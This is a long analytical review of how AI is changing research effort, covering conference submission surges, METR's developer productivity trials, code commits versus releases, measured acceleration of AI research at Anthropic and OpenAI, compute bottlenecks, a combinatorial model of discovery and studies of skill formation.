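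In much of theoretical physics, a computer cannot check whether a paper succeeds. On November 25 a Stanford physicist posted a paper that presented a quantum theory of gravity and listed GPT-6 Astra in the acknowledgements. OpenAI's chief executive and president both shared it. A day later, Oppenheim (2026) argued in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* that the paper does not come close to such a theory, because it sidesteps, ignores or assumes away the problems that stalled this approach in the 1980s. Lean can verify the algebra, but not whether the theory describes gravity. An expert has to judge that for each new proposal, and AI makes proposals easier to write.

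### Twice as many papers for STOC

As in other fields, referees have more to read. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lists 1,665 submissions for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives about 800 for the 2025 and 2026 conferences. This must mean 800 each, because the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027 from growth at similar conferences. Submissions have therefore roughly doubled, although the organisers tried to limit them.

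| Conference | Field | Submissions for 2027 compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| STOC | Theoretical computer science | 1,665, up from about 800 |
| ITCS | Theoretical computer science | up 66% |
| SODA | Algorithms | up 50% |
| ICLR | Machine learning | 60,000, up from 20,000 |

STOC's programme committee has 99 members, so the load has risen from about eight papers per member to 17, and each paper needs several reviewers. The organisers also worry about quality. They write that AI makes it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone studies them, which would leave authors unable to answer questions about their own talks.

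The organisers adopted several rules as an experiment:

- Each author may appear on at most five submissions, and the authors are no longer anonymous.
- Authors must post the complete paper publicly before the deadline.
- An author must explain the work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models but must disclose how they used them.

The video is the most unusual requirement. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides, but a human author has to give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Authors therefore now have to understand a proof to publish it there. The videos also add work, since 1,665 of them at 20 minutes each run to 555 hours, not counting preparation. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) raises the concern that judging videos will hurt non-native English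 speakers, who seem to gain most from AI's help with writing. The limit of five papers could also hurt students whose supervisors publish a lot.

The purpose of disclosure is less clear. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, asks what reviewers should do with the information if AI use doesn't count against a paper. They should look for errors in every paper anyway. AI can take over some of that work. STOC 2026 had already offered authors a tool based on Google's Gemini that checked papers for technical mistakes before submission.

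Universities face a similar problem when they hire. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes a proposal from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, in addition to any number of earlier ones. The candidate would choose the three, and the committee would test the candidate's understanding of them more thoroughly than before, for example in a blackboard talk. If many universities did this, a fourth paper would no longer help anyone get a job, which would remove a reason to write it. Fortnow sees no easy alternative, because candidates will word their AI disclosures carefully once committees use them, many recommendation letters now seem to come from AI, and a long list of papers may only show skill at prompting or access to expensive models.

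### Does a proof count if few people understand it?

One view is that a correct proof counts as a full discovery as soon as a computer has checked it, because others can then use the theorem. Computer scientists had already shown that many problems are hard to approximate if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. With the new proof, those results no longer depend on a conjecture, whether or not anyone understands the proof. Likewise, a programmer can use an algorithm without understanding the proof that it works.

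The opposing view is that people study problems like these largely to learn why something is true and to find methods they can use elsewhere. For example, the theoretical improvement in the new spanning tree algorithm will hardly speed up anyone's software, since α is below 5 for any real network. Most of its value lies in the ideas behind it. The New York Times likewise notes that the Navier–Stokes problem has no clear practical value. Moshkovitz described the construction in the Unique Games proof as "alien craziness" and thinks there may be another proof that uses a more natural construction. If so, researchers have a proof but still lack the explanation they wanted.

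Human understanding might become less necessary if models reuse the methods in one another's proofs. Progress could then continue even if people followed only part of it, though they would find it harder to judge which problems to work on next. Moshkovitz can imagine a good future for mathematicians in which they have creative ideas and AI helps check and carry them out, but that future also requires people who know the field well enough to have such ideas.

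How much understanding matters therefore depends on what a result is for. If people only need to know that a theorem is true, the effort ends once the proof has been checked, but if they want the method, experts also have to work out how the proof works. For the Unique Games Conjecture, that took several of the field's leading researchers about a month, far less than the years Moshkovitz alone had spent looking for a proof.

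## Software and AI research: measured speed against felt speed

Programmers can have a computer test much of what a model writes, as mathematicians can with Lean. Programmers also started using language models earlier than most scientists, and software is one of the few fields in which researchers have timed real work with and without AI. Researchers can use these timings to check the time savings that scientists report in surveys. The timings also matter for research on AI itself, because much of that research is writing and running code.

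### Slower work that felt faster

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, ran the best-known trial in the first half of 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. The trial therefore compared each programmer's work with and without AI, so differences in skill between programmers could not distort the result. When they could use AI, the programmers mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

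The programmers expected beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. But according to the records, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The time spent instructing the AI, waiting for it and correcting its work must have exceeded the time it saved.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that might explain the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards and the programmers' experience with AI tools. Long familiarity with a project probably matters too. Someone who has worked on a program for five years already knows where a change belongs and what the other contributors will accept, so a model can add little and can easily make mistakes.

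Programmers in more ordinary jobs did better, even with simpler tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. The trials gave a random subset of the 4,867 programmers an assistant that suggests how to complete a piece of code. Those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 6% and 46%.

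The METR trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do, because agents have improved greatly since then, but its finding about self-reports is still relevant. The programmers' estimate was wrong by 39 percentage points. Scientists in Google's survey report saving seven hours a week, which is 17.5% of a 40-hour week and less than half that error.

### A trial that programmers no longer wanted to join

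METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who did over 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. This time AI seemed to help. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). These averages correspond to working 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast, but neither result rules out zero effect.

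METR considers the new data unreliable and the estimates probably too low, for several reasons:

- More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.
- Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.
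- Some did not finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one programmer finished none of them.
- People who ran agents often worked on something else in the meantime, which made it hard to say how long a task had taken.

Holding tasks back from a trial can hide a large gain. If AI cuts the time for 30% of a programmer's work by 90% and does nothing for the rest, the programmer's total time falls by 27%. But a trial that includes none of the tasks AI speeds up would show no effect.

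An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tried to estimate the size of this bias. The experiment's overall speed-up was 6%, which rose to about 20% under assumptions the analyst chose to favour a high figure. Any such estimate still depends on a guess about how people who never joined would have performed. METR has considered shorter experiments with better pay, which might persuade more people to give up AI for a while. It could also assign programmers, instead of individual tasks, to work without AI, but even fewer would then agree to join.

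METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more their work was worth to their team with AI (value). The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needs one.

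Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown among the 16 programmers in its trial.

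### Nearly three times the code, 30% more releases

A programmer who finishes each task faster may still not deliver much more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar programmers who had not. They measured coding activity by commits, the changes programmers save to a project. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work in conversation with the programmer brought the total rise to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

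The gain shrank at each later step, as MIT Sloan reports in a summary of the study.

| Stage | Increase among AI users |
|---|---|
| Commits | 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases to users | 30% |

Quartz (2026) reports an even wider gap for the latest tools, with 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps in four app marketplaces, but no rise in total app use.

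They attribute the gap to human bottlenecks and estimate a substitutability between AI and human effort of σ = 0.25, half the value that Jones uses. To see how strong a bottleneck this is, suppose coding was half of the cost of a release and people do no more of the other half than before. If 2.8 times as much coding gets done, the number of releases changes by a factor of

[½ + ½ · 2.8^(−3)]^(−1/3) = 1.24

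where the exponent −3 is (σ − 1)/σ. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise releases by only 26%. The measured 30% is thus about what one would expect if the work around the code, such as deciding what to build and reviewing it, has hardly sped up.

The study did not assign tools at random, and people may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period. The studies of preprints had the same problem. This would exaggerate the gain in commits, but it is less likely to explain the gap between commits and releases, since a busy period should raise both.

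*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a company that had ordered its programmers to double their output with AI. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they enter the product. Accepted requests per programmer rose 2.31-fold by the company's measure, which includes months in which a programmer produced nothing. The share that programmers later had to undo did not rise, so the extra work was not obviously worse.

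The order itself seems to have had little effect. Most of the rise that He and colleagues could explain came from programmers producing more after they adopted AI and continuing to improve as they used it. However, the average number of review comments per request rose by roughly 40% after the order. A target for the number of requests also gives programmers a reason to split their work into smaller requests.

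While requests per programmer rose about 1.7-fold, the company's spending on AI tools rose more than tenfold per request, and so at least 17-fold per programmer. This doesn't include the Cursor editor or reviewers' time. Whether effort per change fell depends on how large this spending was compared with salaries. If a programmer finishes 1.7 times as many changes, each change costs less as long as the tools add less than 70% to the cost of employing that programmer. Releases rose by only 30%, so for each release to cost less, the tools must add less than 30%.

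### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies use agents more heavily than anyone else, and three of them reported on their own research in autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results were uneven across tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involve monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involve writing the code that runs a finished model for its users.

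An agent's success rate does not measure how much it speeds up research, because researchers have to find out which attempts failed and then do those tasks themselves. In a simple example, a task takes a person three hours, instructing the agent and checking its result takes half an hour, and a failed attempt is worthless.

| Share of tasks the agent completes | Researcher's average time per task | Speed-up |
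|---|---|---|
| 23% (all tasks, March) | 2.8 hours | 1.07 times |
| 46% (all tasks, October) | 2.1 hours | 1.4 times |
| 25% (code for running models) | 2.75 hours | 1.09 times |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 1.1 hours | 2.7 times |

Under these assumptions, researchers gain little from agents that succeed a quarter of the time, but the gains grow quickly as the success rate rises. Researchers can do better by giving agents only the tasks that suit them or by intervening when an attempt is failing. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

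The September report also shows that in mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked. Before June, they had run for less total time than the staff worked. Very little of their output concerned high-level planning. Fewer people came to the office hours that several teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

All this AI use counts as research effort. The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day in August and $2,400 in October, at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. At the $95 an hour that Anthropic's researchers assume for a scientist, a working day costs $760, so a researcher with $2,400 of AI costs as much as 4.2 researchers without it. OpenAI's researchers surely earn more than that, and running its own models probably costs the company less than it charges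 customers. If a researcher costs $4,000 a day and uses $2,400 of AI, the ratio is 1.6, so they would have to get more than 1.6 times as much done for the effort per result to fall, leaving aside the cost of experiments.

Google DeepMind found no such acceleration in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It also reports that Google's internal index of model capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing and organisational investment.

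The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities in an interview published on November 29. His account differs from the October report, but both may be true. AI could help a company release models more often without increasing its total progress each year, or AI's contribution could have grown since the October figures. The October report is better evidence because it is based on a measured trend, while the interview included no comparable number.

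### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic is the only company where an outside group has measured the pace of progress. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from August to October, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

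The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests of model ability. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. It fell either because the index had understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

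Readers cannot check the rest because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR took no payment and was free to state its overall conclusions, so its judgement deserves some weight beyond the published index, though outsiders cannot tell how much.

It is also hard to tell how much of an acceleration comes from AI, because, as METR (2026) had warned in July, this requires estimating what every other input contributed. The best score on Epoch AI's index began growing almost twice as fast in April 2024, when agents did little research. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so one good idea about training can double the pace. That jump does not explain METR's result, since METR's comparison period begins at about the same time. METR guesses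 that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. If so, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplies that by about 1.7.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data from released models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Only the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make a lasting acceleration clear. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement also gets harder as models improve.

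Anthropic's public estimate was slightly lower. In August it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

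### How a twelvefold speed-up can double the pace

Anthropic's staff informally report that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive, far more than the doubling METR estimates. Some of the gap may come from the same overconfidence METR found among programmers. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. But Cotra (2026) shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the gap could exist even if the staff are right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

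Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that get more out of the same computing power. Faster researchers affect only the methods. If better methods provided half of the earlier progress and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If they provided two thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra puts the required speedup at 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.

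Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that substitutability is 1, so the rate at which methods improve grows with the square root of researchers' speed. For methods to improve 2 to 3 times as fast, researchers must then become 4 to 9 times as fast. She raises this to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Whether such a speed-up could reinforce itself depends on whether AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements.

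The result is sensitive to her assumption about substitutability. The table shows the overall pace for different researcher speed-ups, assuming that better methods provided half of earlier progress and that computing for experiments grows as before. It does not account for increasing difficulty.

| Researchers' speed-up | Overall pace if σ is close to 1 | Overall pace if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
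| 4 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 9 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 times | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 1.5 times |

In the first case, a twelvefold speed-up of researchers fits METR's main estimate well, and even if the staff overestimate their speed threefold, progress is still 1.5 times as fast as before. In the second case, no speed-up of researchers could double the pace of progress, but a large one could raise it to 1.4 times the old pace, the figure METR gets with all developers' models. The choice between METR's two figures is therefore closely tied to how far faster researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power.

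This also explains why the other measures differ so much. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. More code speeds up the coding part of research, but it speeds up researchers' overall work less, and progress on methods less still. Some of the code is also longer than necessary or does things nobody would have bothered to program by hand.

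### Is computing power the bottleneck?

Researchers can test a new training method only by training models with it, which occupies expensive chips for hours or weeks. O’Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that agents let engineers prepare tests in hours instead of days, but each test still needs cluster time, power and clean data. The queue for chips then grows, as the queue for laboratory tests does in biology and materials science.

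OpenAI's September report gives this argument some support. It calls computing a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of computing had also grown a lot since 2025, so the additional chips may have contributed as much to the record as the agents did.

An incident that month offers a more direct test of whether computing was scarce. OpenAI restricted experiments with its Astra models for security reasons, and within a week computing for one type of Astra training fell by 59%. Researchers quickly used the chips for other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had other experiments waiting. If computing had been plentiful, many of the chips would have stood idle. The episode doesn't show how valuable the other experiments were, because researchers could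 have filled the chips just as quickly with mediocre ones.

METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that computing power does not strictly limit AI research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If computing power were a strict limit, progress could hardly have doubled without a matching increase in chips. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, among other parts, so other researchers cannot examine the reasoning.

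Both could be right if agents help researchers get more from each chip. Agents can find a bug before an experiment starts or stop a training run that has gone wrong, and monitoring runs is the task OpenAI's agents do best. If a fifth of all computing went to runs that fail, and agents stopped each one halfway through, a tenth of the chips would become free for other experiments. These savings run out once little waste remains. The agents also need chips, costing $2,400 per researcher a day, and compete with experiments for a growing share of computing.

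## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In all six cases, AI has made one step of research take much less effort, and a different step now limits how fast the research proceeds. The table compares the cases.

| Case | Step that became cheap | Measured change at that step | Step that now limits progress | Cost of checking | Best evidence on final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday use | Analysis, reading and drafting | Scientists report saving almost seven hours a week | Experiments and data collection | 46% of those who save time spend over a quarter of it on checks | None, since no study counted discoveries |
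| Papers | Writing | 7–25% more preprints per author on arXiv | Review | 32 submissions per invitation to revise for heavily AI-written papers, against 8 for mostly human-written ones | 72% more social science articles by AI users in 2025, in journals of about the same rank |
| Biology and drugs | Predicting a protein's shape | From over $100,000 to a free download | Learning which proteins matter in a disease, then clinical trials | Months for a structure, about nine years of trials for a drug | 16–25% more research on proteins without a known structure, relative to others, but no clear rise in drug research |
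| Materials | Predicting stable crystals | About 1.2 calculations per stable crystal, down from at least 17 | Making and identifying the crystals | Experts have to reanalyse X-ray data by hand | A-Lab made 36 compounds, but critics doubt that any was new |
| Mathematics and theoretical physics | Finding proofs and doing long calculations | A nine-loop calculation for $1,000–2,000 | Understanding results and choosing problems | Very little for a proof's steps, but up to five expert-months for the Yang–Mills theorem | Solutions to famous open problems |
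| Software and AI research | Writing code | 180% more commits | Deciding what to build, review, and computing power | Automatic tests, plus about 40% more review comments per change at one company | 30% more releases, and models at Anthropic improving about twice as fast |

The rows use different units, so nobody can rank the gains exactly, but the gain in final output is usually smaller than the gain in the step that AI makes easier. Software is the clearest example because one study measured both commits and releases. In mathematics the gain hardly shrinks because the proof is the final output, at least for people who only need to know that a theorem is true.

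### Research as a search through combinations

The book chapter *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026; not Google's study of the same title) treats research as a search through a very large number of combinations. A drug molecule combines smaller chemical parts, and a new theory often combines existing ideas. Even 20 ideas allow over a million combinations (2^20 − 1), far too many to try one by one. In this view, AI is useful mainly because it predicts which combinations are worth trying.

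The model divides research into four stages, with the search for a new drug as its example:

- **Question:** α is the chance that a team finds a question in a given period. It might notice that no known molecule blocks a harmful protein.
- **Idea:** the team looks for an approach among combinations of existing ideas. Its chance of finding one is about βA, where A is the stock of ideas. (This β has nothing to do with the β in the growth equation.)
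- **Design:** a model proposes specific molecules, and γ is the chance that a proposed molecule passes its test. The team needs 1/γ tests on average.
- **Testing:** δ is the number of tests one scientist can do in the period.

Multiplying the four gives the number of new ideas per scientist:

new ideas per scientist = α · βA · γ · δ

Dividing by A turns this into research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it, which is αβγδ.

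A team cannot consider every combination, so to get the term βA, Agrawal and colleagues assume that the number it can usefully search is proportional to A. If each combination searched has a small chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − e^(−βA), which is close to βA when βA is small. Existing knowledge then helps new research exactly as much as in Romer's equation, so discoveries do not get harder and a better tool raises growth permanently. If discoveries do get harder, as the evidence on chips and crops suggests, the extra growth fades.

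A tenfold improvement in any stage of the formula would make research ten times as productive, but α, βA and γ are probabilities and can't exceed 1. This creates bottlenecks, because a scientist can't have more successes than tests. When 11% of designed proteins bind to their targets, better designs can raise the number of successes at most ninefold. Once nearly every design works, only faster testing helps. Merely proposing more candidates leaves γ unchanged.

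### Rich data or cheap tests?

Agrawal and colleagues take their conditions for success from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. AI suits a problem if it has too many combinations to search exhaustively, a goal clear enough to train a model on, and enough real or simulated data. They therefore expect large gains in data-rich fields such as biology and medicine, provided that clinical testing does not hold them back. They expect smaller gains in data-poor fields, where people have to guess at new explanations. Their main example is theoretical physics.

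In both biology and materials, AI greatly improved the design stage and testing became the bottleneck, as the chapter's model predicts. The high success rate of AI-discovered drugs in phase 1 trials suggests that γ can rise where companies have plenty of data on what the body tolerates.

The chapter's ranking of fields matches later results poorly. The chapter dates from March 2026, and by the end of November AI had produced a nine-loop calculation and the proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, while drug research had barely changed. The formula explains this better than the contrast between data-rich and data-poor fields. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, so δ is very large. It can also grade a model's practice attempts, so only the budget for generating data limits how much mathematics has. The chapter's caution still seems right for questions that a computer cannot settle,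 such as quantum gravity.

Data can be plentiful for one question in a field and scarce for another. Biologists had plenty of protein structures to train AlphaFold on, but they know much less about what most proteins do in a sick patient. Zhang (2026) argues similarly in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* that every stage of a social science project contains some tasks that researchers can spell out and hand to an agent, and others that need unwritten knowledge of the field. In a literature review, for instance, an agent can find the papers, but an experienced researcher may be better at judging which gap matters. Zhang illustrates this framework with a set of tools for Claude Code but does not test it.

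Simulated data can also be a poor substitute for measurements. Agrawal and colleagues describe how scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million quantum chemistry simulations to look for porous materials that capture carbon dioxide from air. Critics questioned whether the candidates bind the gas well enough, and one of the researchers replied that the team had not set out to "conclusively identify new materials". A model can therefore improve on simulated tests without raising γ in the laboratory. The same may be true of crystals, since A-Lab's success with its targets was not clearly linked to their predicted stability.

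Agrawal and colleagues leave checking out of their model because they treat test results as final. They acknowledge this simplification, but it matters a great deal for materials, as the dispute over A-Lab's compounds shows.

The chapter also predicts that biologists will move into testing and validation as design takes less effort. Its evidence is uncertain, because it cites Cavalli's study of protein laboratories as showing that specialists hired more biologists to validate predictions, while Hill and Stein report that the specialists hired more computer scientists.

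Slow adoption may also explain some of the differences. In the model, gains from AI grow with the share of scientists who know how to use it. The chapter cites a study by Trišović and colleagues in which the median AI model that scientists adopted in 2024 was 26 times smaller than the median released that year. Some fields may have gained little because few people used the best tools.

### When effort per discovery falls, and when it does not

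Effort per discovery has clearly fallen where three conditions all hold: checking a result takes little effort and is reliable, the model has good data or can generate it, and nobody has to wait long for experiments, patients or regulators. The nine-loop calculation and the spanning tree algorithm meet all three. Predicting a protein's shape does too, if a biologist needs only an approximate shape. Software meets them in part, because automatic tests catch many errors but can't show whether a program is worth having.

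The conditions affect research effort in different ways. Without good data, most of a model's suggestions fail. Long waits limit the gain, so effort per discovery stays about level even with an excellent model, which is roughly the situation in drug development. Unreliable output that takes a long time to check is worse, because it can raise effort above its old level.

Effort has probably risen in parts of publishing, where editors and reviewers screen more submissions for each paper they accept, but nobody has shown that total effort per validated result has risen across a whole field. The evidence is also incomplete in materials science, where predicting a crystal takes far less effort than before, but too few new compounds have been confirmed to calculate the effort per confirmed compound.

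Even theoretical work can run into a shortage of reviewers. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic, access to the literature and an instruction to make useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in what they checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months. The agents produced candidate discoveries at very low cost, but the effort per discovery will remain unknown until people find out which results are new and whether anyone needs them.

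### Do new researchers still learn the work?

None of the six cases shows what AI does to the training of new researchers. People can check a model's proof, code or X-ray analysis only if they know the subject, and they usually learn it by doing the tasks that models now do. If today's students learn less, they will need more effort to check such work years from now.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar code library. A random half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors, the skill people most need to check AI's code. The AI group finished the coding task only about two minutes sooner, a difference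 that may be due to chance.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Programmers who asked for explanations or made sure they understood the code averaged between 65% and 86%, depending on their approach, while those who relied on AI to do the thinking averaged between 24% and 39%. However, the programmers chose their own approaches, and only a handful used each one.

Liu, Christian and colleagues ran larger trials for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). People practised fractions with or without GPT-5, then attempted three problems alone. In the first experiment, those who had practised with AI solved 57% and the others 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved too few practice problems, and people with AI could avoid exclusion by copying answers, so more weak participants stayed in that group. When the researchers instead excluded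 people based on a test taken before the practice, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. People who mostly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who asked for hints did about as well as people without AI.

These sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, so they provide little evidence about years of training. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites a longer experiment with 120 people. Those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

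Other experiments found no harm, or even a benefit. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as CRISPR or carbon capture, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. On a test without AI, this group scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. About three quarters of the advantage remained a week later. Students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm to people's performance right after they lost access to AI, and a modest benefit for those with less education.

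The experiments' results probably differ partly because they tested different kinds of learning. People learn fractions and programming through practice, and they lose that practice when a model supplies the answers. The undergraduates mainly had to understand and remember facts about a topic, and AI gave them more time to read about it. Doctoral students need both kinds of learning, so AI may help them catch up with existing knowledge in their field while making them worse at the work itself, unless they use it mostly for explanations and hints.

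### Easier entry into unfamiliar fields

Faster learning about unfamiliar topics would ease the burden of knowledge. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that language models might also replace some of the informal advice that well-connected scientists get from peers. Scientists now seem to move between fields more often. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. The share who published in a field that was new to them rose from 30.4% in 2022 to 35.5% in 2025, well above the earlier trend.

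This rise may have other causes. Scientists whose papers show more signs of AI writing were already moving between fields more before 2023, although the gap has since widened. It is also unclear whether newcomers benefit. Zheng and colleagues measured how far each paper's references departed from its author's earlier reading. The distance grew most among established scientists and stayed about the same among junior ones. Highly cited scientists also gained most from AlphaFold 2. AI seems to help people who already know one field enter another, but there is little evidence that it shortens the years needed to learn a first field.

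Work within teams has changed as well. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) analysed statements of who did what in 117,211 PLOS ONE papers. Since ChatGPT's release, fewer team members have shared each task, and each member has done a narrower range of tasks. The change is concentrated in teams whose members had not worked together before. This pattern fits with people needing less help from colleagues when they have AI, though the timing does not prove that AI caused it. Needing less help saves effort now, but a student who does the statistics alone with a model may miss the chance to learn from a more experienced colleague. Hao and colleagues also found fewer junior members in teams that use AI, so there may be fewer places for junior researchers to learn.

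A more hopeful view is that students will practise judgement earlier. In *Does AI speed up research?*, written with a fellow research assistant, Iyer reports that AI has relieved them of routine data work and left more time to interpret results and propose next steps. Many students also seem reluctant to hand the central parts of their work to AI. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (Angelini and Lyrvall, 2026) analyses a 2025 survey of 3,785 doctoral students in science and medicine, of whom 53% used AI at least weekly. The largest group, 44%, was fairly comfortable using it to find and summarise papers but much less so for writing, analysing data or designing experiments. The students volunteered for the survey, and they may have become more comfortable since.

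Whether easier entry makes up for weaker skills depends on how long each effect lasts. Suppose a scientist trains for six years and then works for 30, spending 10% of that time on checking, which leaves 27 years for other research. If AI shortens training by a year but weaker skills raise the share spent on checking to 15%, the scientist works for 31 years and has 26.4 left for other research. In this invented example, a small loss of skill outweighs the year saved because it lasts for the whole career.

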